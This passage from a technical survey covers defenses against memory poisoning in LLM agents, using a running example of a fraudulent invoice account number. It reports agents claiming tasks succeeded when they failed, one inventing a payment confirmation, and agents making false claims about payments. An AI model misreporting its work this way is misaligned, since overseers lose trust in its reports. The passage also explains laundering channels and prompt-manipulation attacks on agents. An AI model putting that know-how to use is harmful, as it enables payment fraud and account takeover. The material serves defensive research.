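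Each memory entry has to keep its own labels. *AgentKernel* (2026) notes that one combined label for a whole session would soon mark everything in it as both untrusted and secret, which would make most of the memory unusable.

### Laundering

Labels that record where a memory came from help only if they stay attached when the agent processes the text. *Laundering* is the loss of the record that text came from an untrusted source. Louck's *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* identifies three channels through which this happens.

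When the invoice agent summarizes the PDF, it writes "Supplier's account ends in 8842" in its notes. The note is in the agent's words and under the agent's name, so if the system kept no link to the PDF, the note looks like something the agent established itself.

**A trusted tool that repeats untrusted text.** Suppose the agent passes the number to the company's tool for checking account formats, and the tool returns "8842: valid account number". The tool is working correctly, since it was only meant to catch typing errors. But the number now appears in the output of a trusted company system, so the agent may save it as confirmed.

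An attacker can plant several sources that agree. Whoever wrote the PDF might also send the same account number by email and enter it in a comment on the supplier portal. A check that counts matching sources would then find three, all from the same person.

Other researchers have described the summary channel independently. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) shows that summarizing a text can remove its hostile wording and its source but keep the part that triggers an action. It proposes a rule that summarizing must never increase authority. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) introduces a benchmark that tests the effect of losing the source. The benchmark gives an agent the same stored statement with and without its source and compares the agent's actions.

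### TMA-NM

Louck's own defense is TMA-NM, short for Tamper-evident Memory Authority, Non-Malleable. Its central idea is that an attacker should have no way to raise the *authority* of a memory, meaning what the agent may do on the strength of it. Labels have the order untrusted $\sqsubset$ agent $\sqsubset$ trusted. A defense $D$ assigns a label to each memory item $x$, and $\tau$ is any sequence of the three laundering steps. The defense is *malleable* if for some $x$ and $\tau$

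$$D(\tau(x)) \sqsupset D(x)$$

which means that laundering can raise a label without the consent of the user or a trusted source. It is non-malleable if $D(\tau(x)) \sqsubseteq D(x)$ in every case.

A program outside the model labels each piece of text with the channel it came from. Text from the user or an authenticated tool can justify an action. The agent's own notes can inform an action but not justify one. Outside content has no authority, though the agent may quote it with its source.

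An item derived from other items gets the label of its least trusted source, so a summary of the PDF is as untrusted as the PDF. A tool's output is trusted only if the tool is on an approved list and all the inputs to that call were trusted, so the format checker's reply about 8842 stays untrusted.

The rule for tools, if applied strictly, causes a problem for the invoice agent. If the agent takes the supplier's name from an e-mailed invoice and looks it up in the vendor database, the result, 3310, is correct but counts as untrusted because the name came from an untrusted source. A builder could have ordinary code match the invoice to a supplier number and treat the match as trusted, but then a wrong match could send the payment to the wrong supplier.

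### The check before an action

When the agent proposes a consequential action, TMA-NM decides as follows:

1. Take the value that matters for security from the proposed call, such as the account to be paid.
2. Find the recalled untrusted items that led to this value. If there are none, allow the action.
3. Count the independent trusted sources that confirm the value. If there are at least two, raise the authority of the untrusted items and allow the action.
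4. Otherwise, look for a fresh user approval of this exact action. If there is one, use it up and allow the action.
5. Otherwise, refuse.

On July 13 the agent proposes to pay 8842 because of the June note. No trusted source confirms that number, so the program refuses the payment unless a person approves it. If the agent instead proposes 3310 after a trusted lookup, the program allows the payment at step 2.

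In step 2, the program has to track where the agent took the account number from, because Louck intends values from a trusted tool to pass without a prompt. A genuine invoice usually prints the supplier's correct account number, so an untrusted document will often contain the same number as the vendor database. If the program only searched for untrusted documents containing the number, it would request approval for nearly every genuine invoice.

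The $48,200 amount is harder to verify. It comes from the supplier, so if the builder treats it as security-relevant, it needs two confirmations or an approval. A contract and a purchase order might provide the confirmations. However, two sources count as independent only if they have separate identities and administrators and no common source of data, so two records in the same purchasing system would not qualify.

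In a test on three models, no attack succeeded when the attacker controlled one trusted source, but 67% succeeded when the attacker controlled two independent sources. When the two sources shared an upstream system, 67% of attacks succeeded if the program counted them separately, and none did if it counted them as one. Louck recommends requiring two confirmations for routine, reversible actions and at least three for large payments. Few companies are likely to have three independent records of a supplier's bank account, so a person would have to review large payments.

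The user's approval covers one tool, one value and one amount, and works once. If anything changes between approval and payment, the approval is void. Jiang and colleagues' PerMIT hides untrusted memories from the agent until someone confirms the exact text, but that confirmation then stays valid for that value and tool, with no limit on time or purpose. This saves people from approving the same thing repeatedly. But if someone had correctly approved 8842 for a payment in June, PerMIT would let the agent use it again on July 13, after 8842 had expired.

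TMA-NM also logs each write, each increase in authority and each decision. Every log entry includes a hash of the previous one, so editing an entry later breaks the chain of hashes. Removing the log did not change how many attacks succeeded, which is expected because the log is meant for investigating afterward.

### What the three theorems establish

Louck described the system in TLA+, a language in which a program can check every state that a model of a system can reach. The model has three memory slots and at most two sessions, and it requires two confirmations. The security condition is that no item of untrusted origin may authorize a consequential action without those confirmations or a fresh user approval. Within this model:

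- **Malleable checks fail (T1).** Any check that decides from an entry's content, or from a derivation link that depends on the content, breaks the condition. The counterexample takes three steps: untrusted text enters memory, the agent paraphrases it, and the agent acts.
- **Labeling at the time of writing is necessary (T2).** Without it, the model reaches a state that breaks the condition.
- **TMA-NM's rules are sufficient (T3).** The condition holds in all 3,270 reachable states.

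A further check found that no single step can lead from a safe state to an unsafe one. Part of the argument that this holds for any number of memories and sessions was made by hand. PerMIT's main guarantees for a single user, which concern exact approvals, are proved in the proof checker Lean for runs of any length.

The sufficiency theorem is less surprising than it sounds, because the model lets the agent act only when the security condition is already met. It does establish that, if the labels are right, writing, paraphrasing and confirming cannot bypass the check. Whether T1 applies to a real product depends on whether paraphrasing can break that product's links between entries, which also matters for the benchmark.

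### The benchmark and its versions of the rivals

MEM-INV-Bench, also by Louck, covers actions such as payments and settings changes across 12 business areas, including finance and procurement. The main comparison used eight models, mostly from 2025, such as Claude Opus 4.1.

| Defense | Direct attacks that succeeded | Laundering attacks that succeeded | Confirmed legitimate actions allowed | Unconfirmed legitimate actions allowed without asking |
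|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Judging content | 0% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Tracking derivation (MemLineage-style) | 0% | 47% | 100% | 0% |
| Labels within one session (Fides- and CaMeL-style) | 84% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| TMA-NM | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

TMA-NM stopped all 192 attempts through each laundering channel. It also stopped every attack in 96 runs on Mem0, where half the attacks succeeded against an undefended agent. Mem0 rewrites entries, but the labels survived because TMA-NM keeps them in its own record.

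These zeros are believable because the attacks all relied on values from untrusted sources, and the rule refuses such values whatever the model does. The comparison with other designs is weaker evidence, because a single author built the defense, the benchmark and the versions of the rival designs used in it, and each rival has more in its favor than its row shows.

The Fides- and CaMeL-style version treats all recalled memory as clean, so it necessarily does exactly as badly as no defense. We can't infer from this how a version that stores its labels would do. The content judge allows an action if a supporting memory looks harmless or if two memories agree. Louck likens this judge to SuperLocalMemory, but that system scores the behavior of the agents that write memories rather than their text.

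In the MemLineage-style version, the agent's summary loses its link to the untrusted source, so the defense treats the summary as trusted. MemLineage itself can lose links this way, but in its simplest mode it records everything the agent retrieved before writing a memory as a parent of that memory, and paraphrasing does not remove the record. Ouyang and Hou tested a document that an agent summarized in one session and recalled in the next. The summary kept its untrusted parent, and MemLineage blocked the action.

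Louck tried a stricter version that refuses whenever the link is missing. The success rate of attacks through summaries fell from 78% to 0%, but attacks through a trusted tool's echo still succeeded 74% of the time, and the defense blocked every legitimate action with an unclear history. TMA-NM's clearest advantage is therefore against echo attacks. Ouyang and Hou acknowledge that an authenticated tool can return text an attacker has influenced, but their three main attacks don't test that case separately.

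The perfect score for legitimate actions also depended on having two independent sources available to confirm the value. In a related test, removing the option of confirmation reduced the share of tasks TMA-NM completed from 96% to 77%. Louck has not measured how often two such sources exist in a real company.

### Where the guarantee stops

This defense works only if text is labeled with the correct source when it enters the system. TMA-NM assumes that no attacker controls the user's channel, but outside text often reaches that channel. If an employee copies the onboarding PDF into the chat and asks the agent to pay the invoice, the system labels the account ending in 8842 as the user's own words, and it can then justify a payment. The pre-filled prompts that Microsoft found behind "Summarize with AI" buttons also enter through the user's channel. An interface could partly fix this by labeling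 pasted or pre-filled text separately from typed text.

A trusted tool that an attacker has taken over poses a similar problem. Requiring two confirmations helps when the value also comes from an untrusted memory, but a value that comes only from the compromised tool passes at step 2 without any confirmation.

The guarantee also covers only actions that the builder has classed as consequential, which should include edits that trigger workflows. It does not cover the agent's answers. The agent may tell an employee that the supplier's account ends in 8842, and the employee may then pay that account manually. TMA-NM would attach the source to the answer, but this helps only if the employee reads it.

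A last difficulty is working out which memory a value came from. TMA-NM reads the account number exactly from the payment call, but if the agent assembled that number from fragments in several documents, the program may not connect it to any of them. Fixing this would require tracking each value, as Fides and CaMeL do, which Louck leaves to future work.

### Tracking parents with MemLineage

MemLineage scores each entry from 0 (trusted) to 3 (external), so a higher number means less trust. A new entry $c$ gets the worst score among the parents that influenced it enough:

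$$\text{trust}(c) = \max_{p \in P_c} \mathbf{1}[w(p,c) > \theta]\cdot \text{trust}(p)$$

$P_c$ is the set of parents, $w(p,c)$ is the estimated influence of parent $p$ between 0 and 1, and $\theta$ is a threshold the operator chooses. In the simplest mode, every parent has weight 1. This never misses a recorded parent, but it marks a note as untrusted even if the untrusted document did not influence the note.

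A more selective mode uses a second model to estimate the influence, but links can fail in this mode. Suppose the estimate is 0.9 at the first rewriting and falls by 30% with each later one. At the fifth it is $0.9 \times 0.7^4 \approx 0.22$, so with a threshold of 0.3 the parent no longer counts. If no other parent counts, the formula gives 0 and the entry becomes trusted. An attacker who got the second model to return low estimates would make the entry trusted in one step.

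MemLineage therefore works best in its simplest mode, with an added rule that refuses any sensitive action based on an entry without recorded parents. In Ouyang and Hou's tests, that rule stopped an attack that left the parent out. It also blocked one of four harmless workflows, the one in which the user had directly saved an instruction to send an e-mail.

MemLineage can do more than allow or refuse a call, which is all TMA-NM does. It can check each argument separately and replace an untrusted value with a trusted one. For the July invoice, it could replace 8842 with 3310, make the payment and record both numbers. Ouyang and Hou compared this with a cruder rule that refuses every sensitive action when untrusted text is in the context. They tested 13 legitimate actions that drew on both trusted and untrusted sources. The cruder rule completed none of them, while checking each argument completed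 9 and blocked all 13 of the attacker's values.

In another test, six banking attacks all succeeded against a deliberately gullible agent without MemLineage, and none succeeded with it. The agent completed the user's own task in four of the six cases when MemLineage could replace values, and in two when it could only refuse. But the benchmark came with labels showing MemLineage which values were trustworthy, whereas a company would have to label its own bills and contacts as they arrived. Most of the other results come from scripted tests without a live model. Replacing values also carries a risk, because an outdated vendor database would automatically supply the wrong account.

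### Scoring the writer with SuperLocalMemory

SuperLocalMemory lets several agents share one memory and gives each of them a trust score. In Bhardwaj's evaluation, the score is

$$\text{trust} = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + \beta}$$

where $\alpha$ grows with good behavior, such as consistent entries, and $\beta$ with bad behavior, such as entries that contradict others. Each agent starts at $2/3$. Below a configurable limit, 0.3 by default, it can no longer write or delete.

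In simulations with 200 operations per agent, well-behaved agents ended at about 0.95 and one that poisoned the memory throughout ended at 0.05. The harder case was an agent that behaved normally for 100 operations and then wrote false entries for the next 100. Its score fell from 0.902 to 0.249, below the limit, but probably late. If each false entry adds the same amount to $\beta$, the score passes 0.3 at

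$$\frac{1/0.3 - 1/0.902}{1/0.249 - 1/0.902} \approx 0.77$$

of the way through, after about 77 false entries. An attacker who wants to redirect one payment needs only one.

The scores are better suited to finding a faulty or compromised agent among many. They need no extra model calls, and because each entry names its writer, an operator who finds such an agent can isolate everything it wrote. The scores would not help with the June note, because the invoice agent copied the PDF's account number accurately and has otherwise behaved well. Its score is therefore high, and the note gets the same score.

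## Checking a change before it is committed

Provenance protects the company only if a program checks it before the payment goes out. Most business systems already test a requested change before committing it, but the usual tests would allow the payment to 8842.

### Why ordinary checks pass a wrong payment

Suppose on July 13 the invoice agent asks to pay the supplier $48,200 to the account ending in 8842. A permission check confirms that the agent may use the payment tool. A schema check confirms that every argument is present and has the right type. Database constraints might require that the supplier exists, the amount is positive and the invoice is unpaid. The request passes all these checks because none compares the account with the one the supplier uses.

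A company could add a constraint that the account in a payment must equal the account in the vendor database. This would provide most of the protection the account argument needs. But somebody has to write such a rule for each consequential argument, and some arguments have no record to compare them with.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, sets out what the missing rules have to cover. The paper's example is a programming agent that reads the log of a failed build. The log can properly tell the agent which file failed, but it should have no power to mark a change as approved. For each protected argument, the rule is

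$$W \not\to X \quad \text{unless} \quad W \to D_{\text{authorized}} \to X$$

$W$ is any text an outsider could have written or influenced, and $X$ is the protected argument. $D$ is a value that trusted code has validated for that one argument. An invoice's amount could therefore be used in the payment's amount field once a program has compared it with the contract, but that check would not allow the invoice's text to determine the account.

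The call itself also needs authority, even when every value in it is correct. If the agent reads a false notice that yesterday's transfer failed, it may repeat the transfer with the correct payee, account and amount, making a payment that should not happen.

In a test on 400 programming tasks, the system completed 231 safely and let no unauthorized value, effect or call through. However, the guarantee depends on the validating code, and a validator that accepts any well-formed account number would release account number 8842.

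### An older answer: the Clark–Wilson model

Accountants faced this problem long before language models existed. In 1987, David Clark and David Wilson compared military and commercial security policies and described how a business keeps its data correct despite mistakes and fraud. In their model, a *well-formed transaction* takes the data from one consistent state to another, and only approved programs may carry one out. The model also requires *separation of duty*, which means that whoever certifies a transaction cannot also carry it out.

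The parts of the model fit an agent quite well:

| Part of the model | What it means | For the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained data | Data whose correctness the system protects | Vendor database, payment records |
| Unconstrained data | Input that nobody has validated | Invoices, PDFs, memories, and the agent's own requests |
| Transformation procedure | An approved program, the only route to constrained data | The payment program, including its commit check |
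| Verification procedure | A test that the constrained data is valid | Comparing payment records with bank and supplier statements |
| Allowed relation | Which user may run which program on which data | This agent may request payment of open invoices |

The model requires an approved program to handle every possible input safely, either by turning it into valid data or by rejecting it. If the agent's requests are treated as unvalidated input, the builder doesn't have to decide how far to trust the language model. A better language model makes fewer bad requests, but the program still checks every request.

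Consistent records can still be wrong, since the books would also balance after a payment to 8842. The payment program therefore needs a *commit check*, a test outside the model that compares the request with a source the PDF's author could not edit. Separation of duty, which requires two parties to complete a change, gives further protection because both would have to make the same mistake. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* traces TMA-NM's two-confirmation rule to this principle. A second agent that searches the same memory adds little separation.

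### Meta's support assistant

In the spring of 2026, attackers took over Instagram accounts through an AI support assistant because one such comparison was missing. The assistant, High Touch Support, helped people who were locked out of their accounts and could have a password reset link sent to an email address they supplied.

According to Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, the system did not properly verify that this address matched the one on the account. It sent the link to the new address instead of rejecting the request. Whoever received the link could set a new password and log in, unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity.

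The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people affected. It dates the breach to April 17 and its discovery to May 31, more than six weeks later. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that Meta notified "at least" that many people. But Meta's letter calls its Nebraska count of 37 an upper bound because some owners may have logged in themselves. The total may also overstate the number of takeovers for the same reason. SecurityWeek's *Meta Says 20000 Instagram Accounts Hacked via AI Tool Abuse* lists the Obama White House and the retailer Sephora among the accounts affected. Some of the stolen accounts were reportedly sold.

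The false premise was the requester's claim that the account was theirs and that the link should go to this address. Nobody had poisoned a document or a memory. As Whittaker describes it, the attackers simply asked, so a filter that looks for hidden instructions would have found none. Origin labels might even have made matters worse, because the user's identity was in doubt but the claim came through the user's channel, which many designs treat as trusted.

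Meta says the assistant "worked properly and functioned as intended" and blames a bug in a separate code path, while Whittaker writes that hackers tricked the chatbot. The difference matters little to someone building an agent, because no conversation could have established who owned the account. Either way, comparing two addresses would have stopped the reset, however persuasive the attacker was.

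Meta disabled the tool and promised to fix the comparison before bringing it back. A strict match turns away owners who have lost access to their old mailbox, so they need another way to prove ownership, such as a phone number already on the account.

### How LedgerAgent tests each write

Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues (2026), in *LedgerAgent*, built a general version of this comparison for customer service agents. It works in five steps:

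1. The agent calls a tool that reads data, for example to fetch a flight reservation. Ordinary code stores the returned record in a *ledger*, a dictionary $L: \mathcal{P} \to \mathcal{V}$ that links fixed paths $\mathcal{P}$, such as "reservations" plus a booking number, to the values $\mathcal{V}$ that tools have returned. The model cannot write to it.
2. Before each turn, the code copies the whole ledger into the context, so the model doesn't have to search the conversation for a record.
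3. When the model proposes a write action, a gate tests the call against rules that the developer has coded. One rule requires a refund to go to a payment method that appears in the customer's records.
4. The gate allows the call, removes it and tells the model which rule it broke, or refuses the action altogether.
5. A successful write does not update the ledger. The agent must read the record again, so its own report of success never becomes a stored fact.

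In one test, a simulated customer asked to cancel a basic economy ticket and said they would not accept a refusal. The ledger showed that the customer had bought the ticket more than 24 hours earlier, without insurance, and that the airline had not canceled any of the flights, so the airline's policy forbade the cancellation. The model proposed it anyway, and the gate blocked it.

The researchers ran each task four times, with and without the ledger. The table gives the share of tasks that the agent completed correctly all four times:

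| Model | Airline | Retail | Telecom | Telehealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 44.0% → 52.0% | 24.6% → 41.2% | 71.9% → 64.0% | 10.0% → 15.8% |
| GLM-5 | 40.0% → 56.0% | 26.3% → 35.1% | 50.9% → 62.3% | 15.8% → 10.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 36.0% → 40.0% | 7.0% → 21.1% | 53.5% → 58.8% | 5.0% → 15.0% |

Results improved in ten of the twelve cases. Telehealth had only 20 tasks and no gate rules, so any effect there came from the ledger alone. The telecom results are less encouraging than they look, because the average success rate over single attempts fell for all three models, from 90.8% to 76.5% for Kimi K2.5. In 98.7% of the remaining telecom failures, the agent never took a required action. A gate cannot prevent these failures because it only checks actions the agent proposes.

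These models are behind the frontier of late 2026, but the benefit was not limited to weak models. GPT-5.2, the strongest model tested, gained 15.5 percentage points on average in single attempts at the airline and retail tasks.

### When the read itself is poisoned

Uddin and colleagues did not test LedgerAgent against attackers, and it treats whatever its reading tools return as true. Suppose a builder adapts it for invoices, and one tool reads supplier documents. If the code stores the contents of the onboarding PDF under the supplier's record, the ledger will list 8842 as an observed fact. The payment would then pass a rule that the account must appear in the ledger.

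The builder can prevent this by letting only the vendor database tool fill in the supplier's account number. The PDF's contents can be stored under a separate path that no payment rule uses. An attacker then has to get the false number into the vendor database itself.

LedgerAgent does not count a missing record as a violation unless a rule explicitly requires evidence. If the rule leaves that out, an agent could pay any account without ever looking up the supplier. The gate also never fetches records itself, so it depends on the agent having read the right one. For payments, a commit check that does its own lookup is safer.

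### Agents that could have checked

*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that giving an agent access to the records is not enough, which weakens the case for the simpler option of telling the agent to check them itself. The study covered 2,583 emails between agents that ran competing vending machine businesses for a simulated year. The agents used 13 different models, and a program compared the factual claims in their emails with the simulator's log.

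It found 137 false claims about payments. The agents could have checked every one with their banking tool, which listed their recent transactions. In 73% of cases, the agent had read that list within the previous simulated day, and in the rest it had read it earlier.

Agents rarely checked their claims just before writing an email. Of 755 emails with a claim that a tool could settle, only 20.5% came directly after a check of at least one such claim. Claims were also no more accurate after a check. Of those made directly after a relevant check, 44.1% were false, compared with 29.1% of the rest. This difference could be due to chance after accounting for the type of claim and the model. Agents may also check more when a situation is confusing.

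These were claims in emails between competitors, and a payment agent has less reason to mislead anyone. Some of the false claims may have been lies, although the agents' reasoning summaries almost never showed this. The cause hardly matters for a commit check, because the model produced a false statement even though the correct record was available and often recently read. A rule in the prompt to "verify before paying" relies on the same model to find the right record and use it correctly, so the comparison should run in code that the model cannot skip.

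### Sorting writes by harm and reversibility

In a full procedure, the builder decides before any request arrives how much checking each kind of write needs. This should depend on how much harm a wrong write could do and whether the company can undo it, because checking every write equally would overwhelm the people who approve changes.

| Write | Harm if wrong | Can the company take it back? | Checking needed |
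|---|---|---|---|
| Add a comment to an invoice | Small, if no trigger reads it | Yes | A log entry |
| Set an invoice to "approved" | The whole amount, if a trigger pays it | Only until the trigger runs | The same as for a payment |
| Pay a supplier | The whole amount | Often not | Lookup, approval, second lookup |
| Change a supplier's account or phone number | Every later payment | The record, but not the payments | Call to the supplier, second person |

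The bottom row matters even though anyone can change a field back. Until someone does, an agent that pays the account on file will send money to the wrong account, even if the agent itself makes no mistake.

Comments can also be dangerous, because a comment can start a bot or a later workflow. Santos-Grueiro treats a field as harmless only if the receiving system demonstrably does nothing with it, so a comment that triggers further action needs the same protection as any other consequential argument. The gate rejects fields that nobody has classified.

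### Re-reading the value

When a payment request arrives, the commit check looks up the account in the vendor database and compares it with the account in the request. It should not use a copy from the agent's context, because that copy may be hours old or from another source.

The lookup has to start from the supplier. A check that only searched the vendor database for 8842 would also pass if the account belonged to a different supplier, so it would miss errors where an agent mixes up two genuine records.

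If the accounts match, the request moves on. If not, the check can return the account on file to the agent, much as LedgerAgent's gate returns the violated rule to the model. The mismatch should also go to whoever maintains the vendor records, since the supplier may have changed banks.

### Confirming a change through a contact already on file

To check the new account, someone should call the supplier on a number the company had before the account appeared. A number from the PDF or the e-mail announcing the change is useless, because whoever invented the account could also have supplied the number. Asking the supplier to state the account is better than asking whether 8842 is correct, because a busy clerk may simply say yes.

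The agent should not decide on its own who can authorize a change. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, Lia and Dipta (2026) tested 16 models on tasks in which someone other than the user tried to change the user's request. In one task, the user has chosen a new password, and a contact sends an e-mail suggesting a different one. The contact is a real person in the simulated world but has no authority over the task.

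With this hazard added, Claude Fable 5.1's success rate fell from 96.6% to 45.6%, and GPT-6 Astra's from 90.8% to 66.7%. When the researchers combined it with other hazards, agents that read such a message obeyed it in 46.2% of runs, compared with 19.5% for instructions planted in a record. The models seem to have learned to be somewhat suspicious of hidden instructions, but much less suspicious of polite requests from familiar people.

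The check before a commit needs a list of who may change each value. A supplier's salesperson may be genuine and well known to the company but still have no authority to change the supplier's bank details by e-mail.

### An approval screen that shows sources

A large payment also needs a person's approval. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a long-standing problem, known as "what you see is what you sign", in which people approve what a screen displays but the system may carry out something else. European payment rules address this by tying the authentication code to a specific amount and payee. The paper's protocol extends this link to every material field of the transaction. TMA-NM's single-use approvals follow the same principle.

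Linking the approval to the payment ensures that the person approved this account. It doesn't help them judge whether the account is right. For that, the screen should show where each value came from and what the official record contains:

| Value | Requested | Source | Official record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | Ending in 8842 | Agent's note of June 8, from an onboarding PDF; expired June 30 | Ending in 3310 |
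| Amount | $48,200 | Invoice | Agrees with the contract |

With this table, an approver can see in a few seconds the problem that an agent's summary would hide.

The source column is harder to fill in because tracking individual values through a language model remains an open problem, as *Kairos* (2026) notes. Asking the agent for its source would only produce another claim that needs checking. Instead, a program can search the retrieved documents, memories and official records for the exact value and list every match. This works well for account numbers, which are long and distinctive, but poorly for a round amount or the word "approved", which may appear in dozens of places. When the program finds no match, the screen should show the source as unknown.

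### Rechecking at execution and holding triggers

Approval and execution may be hours apart. If someone approves the invoice at 4 p.m. and the transfer runs overnight, the vendor record can change in between. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, state the condition for a commit as

$$\text{commit}(T) \Rightarrow \text{valid}(T, C_t) \land \text{staged}(E) \land \text{recoverable}(W, D)$$

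$T$ is everything the agent wants to change in one task. $C_t$ combines the user's intent, the agent's authority and the company's policy at time $t$. The outside effects $E$, such as transfers and messages, must still be pending, and the system must be able to undo the writes $W$ and deletions $D$. Because $C_t$ can change overnight, a task that was valid at 4 p.m. must also be valid when the money is sent.

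Before paying the invoice, the payment program would reread the vendor record, confirm that the invoice is still unpaid and compare the call with the one the person approved. If anything differed, the approval would lapse. The program should keep the record locked from this check through the transfer so that no other program can change the account in between.

Cordon holds outside effects in an *outbox* until it has checked the whole task. In tests on 45 risky workflows, such as leaks of secret data and mass deletions, all 45 harmful effects went through without protection. Stand-ins for existing defenses stopped 14 in time, detected 5 too late and missed 26, while Cordon stopped them all. The result supports waiting until the whole task is visible, but it doesn't show that Cordon would detect that 8842 is wrong, because none of the workflows depended on a false account number.

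An outbox also controls only the effects that pass through it, so it cannot stop a transfer that a workflow trigger starts inside the accounting system. Changing an invoice's status to "approved" can start such a transfer, so that edit itself has to wait. A simple solution is to let the agent set only a separate status, such as "pending review", that activates no workflow trigger. The commit check sets the status to "approved" after every test has passed.

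New bank details can wait in the same way. The proposed account goes into its own field while the old account stays in force. If the company has reason to think the old account has closed, it holds payments to that supplier. The builder must also make sure that no other system copies the pending field as though it were final.

### Preventing duplicate payments

A payment request can return an error that doesn't show whether the money went out, and an agent that tries again may pay twice. Lia and Dipta simulated this kind of error by making a write return the same message whether or not the change had gone through. Agents mishandled it in about half of runs, either repeating a write that had succeeded or not repeating one that had failed.

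In 41.3% of the mishandled runs, the change took effect twice. In 51.2%, the application refused the repeated request, which shows that a check outside the model can stop many repeated changes. The strongest models handled the fault well by themselves. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra completed about as many tasks with it as without it, while GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate fell from 92.5% to 79.1%.

The usual protection is an *idempotency key*, a label that stays the same when a program repeats a request. The payment system carries out the first request with a given key and ignores any later one. Chen and colleagues attach a key to every entry in the outbox. After a crash, Cordon resends an effect only if it has evidence that the earlier attempt failed.

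The choice of key matters when memory is unreliable. If the key includes the account number, a payment to account 8842 and a later one to account 3310 for the same invoice look like two different payments, and the company may send $48,200 twice. A key made from the supplier's number and the invoice number blocks the second payment. Genuine part payments on the same invoice would then need their own numbers.

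### The $48,200 invoice under these checks

On July 13, the agent retrieves the June note and requests a payment to account 8842. The commit check looks up the supplier, finds account 3310 and returns the request. The agent tries again with 3310, and the invoice stays in "pending review" while a person checks the account, the amount and their sources. After the person approves it, the payment program rereads the vendor record overnight, finds the same account, sets the status to "approved" and allows one transfer, which pays the supplier. The next morning, whoever maintains the vendor records calls the supplier to ask about 8842.

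This can still go wrong if the approval screen lets a person override the mismatch. Someone with a long queue at the end of the day may read "supplier has new account" and approve it, even with 3310 displayed beside it. It is safer to offer no override, so that anyone who believes 8842 is right must change the vendor record, which requires a phone call and a second person. A hurried employee can undermine that too, by calling the number printed on the invoice. Sending people fewer requests probably helps more than adding warnings, and the lookup allows this by settling routine cases without human review.

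An error in the system of record is harder to catch. Suppose somebody copied 8842 from the PDF into the vendor database in June. On July 13 the lookup returns 8842, which matches the request. The approval screen lists the vendor database as the source, which looks more reassuring than a PDF. The overnight check finds no change, and nobody calls the supplier because there is no mismatch. The money goes to the wrong account even though each safeguard worked as designed.

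An entry that was correct when written could cause the same payment. If 8842 really was the supplier's temporary account in June, a database with no field for an end date would still return it in July.

The check therefore has to apply to the June edit. If the company had treated that edit as a high-harm write, the new account would have stayed pending until someone called the supplier. The approval screen can give the company a second chance to catch a bad change by showing when the account last changed, who changed it and whether the company has paid it before. Someone should also call before the first payment to a recently changed account, even when all the records match.

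The confirmation call is only useful if the phone number on record is really the supplier's. In the attack on Salesforce's Einstein, the assistant overwrote customers' contact details. An attacker who could change a supplier's phone number this way would receive the confirmation call. A new phone number should therefore be confirmed through the old one, and a recently changed number should not be used to confirm a new bank account.

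If both records are false and old enough to seem established, no check before the commit is likely to catch the error. The company may learn of it only when the supplier's next statement shows the invoice as unpaid, and will then have to reverse a transfer.

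## Testing an agent and counting the cost of its defenses

A builder can test an agent's safeguards by planting false documents in a copy of the company's systems and counting the wrong changes the agent makes. This can reveal a failed safeguard earlier and at less expense than waiting for a supplier to complain.

### Why the database decides the result

Agents often report success when they have failed, so a tester can't rely on the agent's own report, even though it is the easiest thing to check. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) compared agents' closing messages with the database in 9,876 simulated customer service runs. In 45–48% of the failed airline and retail runs, the agent claimed to have completed the task. The figure was 3% for telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result, though other differences between the tasks may explain part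 of the gap.

Asking a second model to read the transcript hardly helps to catch false successes. When the best of five judging models flagged 10% of the runs in Advani's test, it found 13% of the false successes, barely more than the 10% expected from random selection. The judges tended to rate a run as successful if its closing message was confident.

The agents in that study ran on models such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, but newer models have the same fault. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites Anthropic's admission that Claude Opus 5 can pass other agents' claims on to users without verifying them, and OpenAI's report that GPT-5.6 overclaimed success in coding work.

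An agent that misreports what happened can also go on to write false records. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), an agent clicked a Pay button and claimed to see a confirmation that its tools had never returned. It then created real calendar entries from reservation details it had never seen.

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* therefore defines the outcome of a test as the final state of the environment. If an agent says it has booked a flight, the tester checks the database for the reservation. Salesforce adds that the tester should check for changes that should not have happened. The invoice agent fails if it pays the account ending in 3310 but also overwrites the supplier's phone number.

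The final state can also be right by luck. Advani cites a study in which 27–78% of the runs that a benchmark counted as successes had broken a required procedure. An agent that copies 3310 from the invoice without looking it up will pay the right account until it receives a false invoice. Runs pass or fail on the final state of the database, but testers should also keep the transcripts to find such cases.

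### What "attack success" means

Attack rates from different studies are hard to compare because the studies count different events. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, an attack succeeds when the agent stores the planted content, while in *MemoryDojo* it succeeds when the agent obeys the content in the session where it first reads it. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) has the strictest definition, which requires evidence of the attack's consequence in an outside service's records.

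| What the study counts | Study | When the June note would count |
|---|---|---|
| Content stored | *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, as "attack success" | The agent saves 8842 on June 8 |
| Content obeyed at once | *MemoryDojo*, as "attack success" | The agent pays 8842 on June 8 |
| Content recalled | *MemoryDojo*, as "retrieval success" | The note is in the context on July 13 |
| Content reflected in a response | *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, also as "retrieval success" | The agent gives 8842 in an answer or a tool call |
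| Attacker's value in an executed call | *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters* | The agent calls the payment tool with 8842 |
| Consequence recorded outside the agent | Chen and colleagues, as "end-to-end attack success" | The payment service's records show a transfer to 8842 |

A test that stops after the first session can make an agent look safer than it is. When the attack text was tuned to Graphiti, *MemoryDojo*'s agent obeyed it immediately in only 4% of runs but obeyed it during a later task in 30%.

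### MemSecBench: from a planted memory to its consequence

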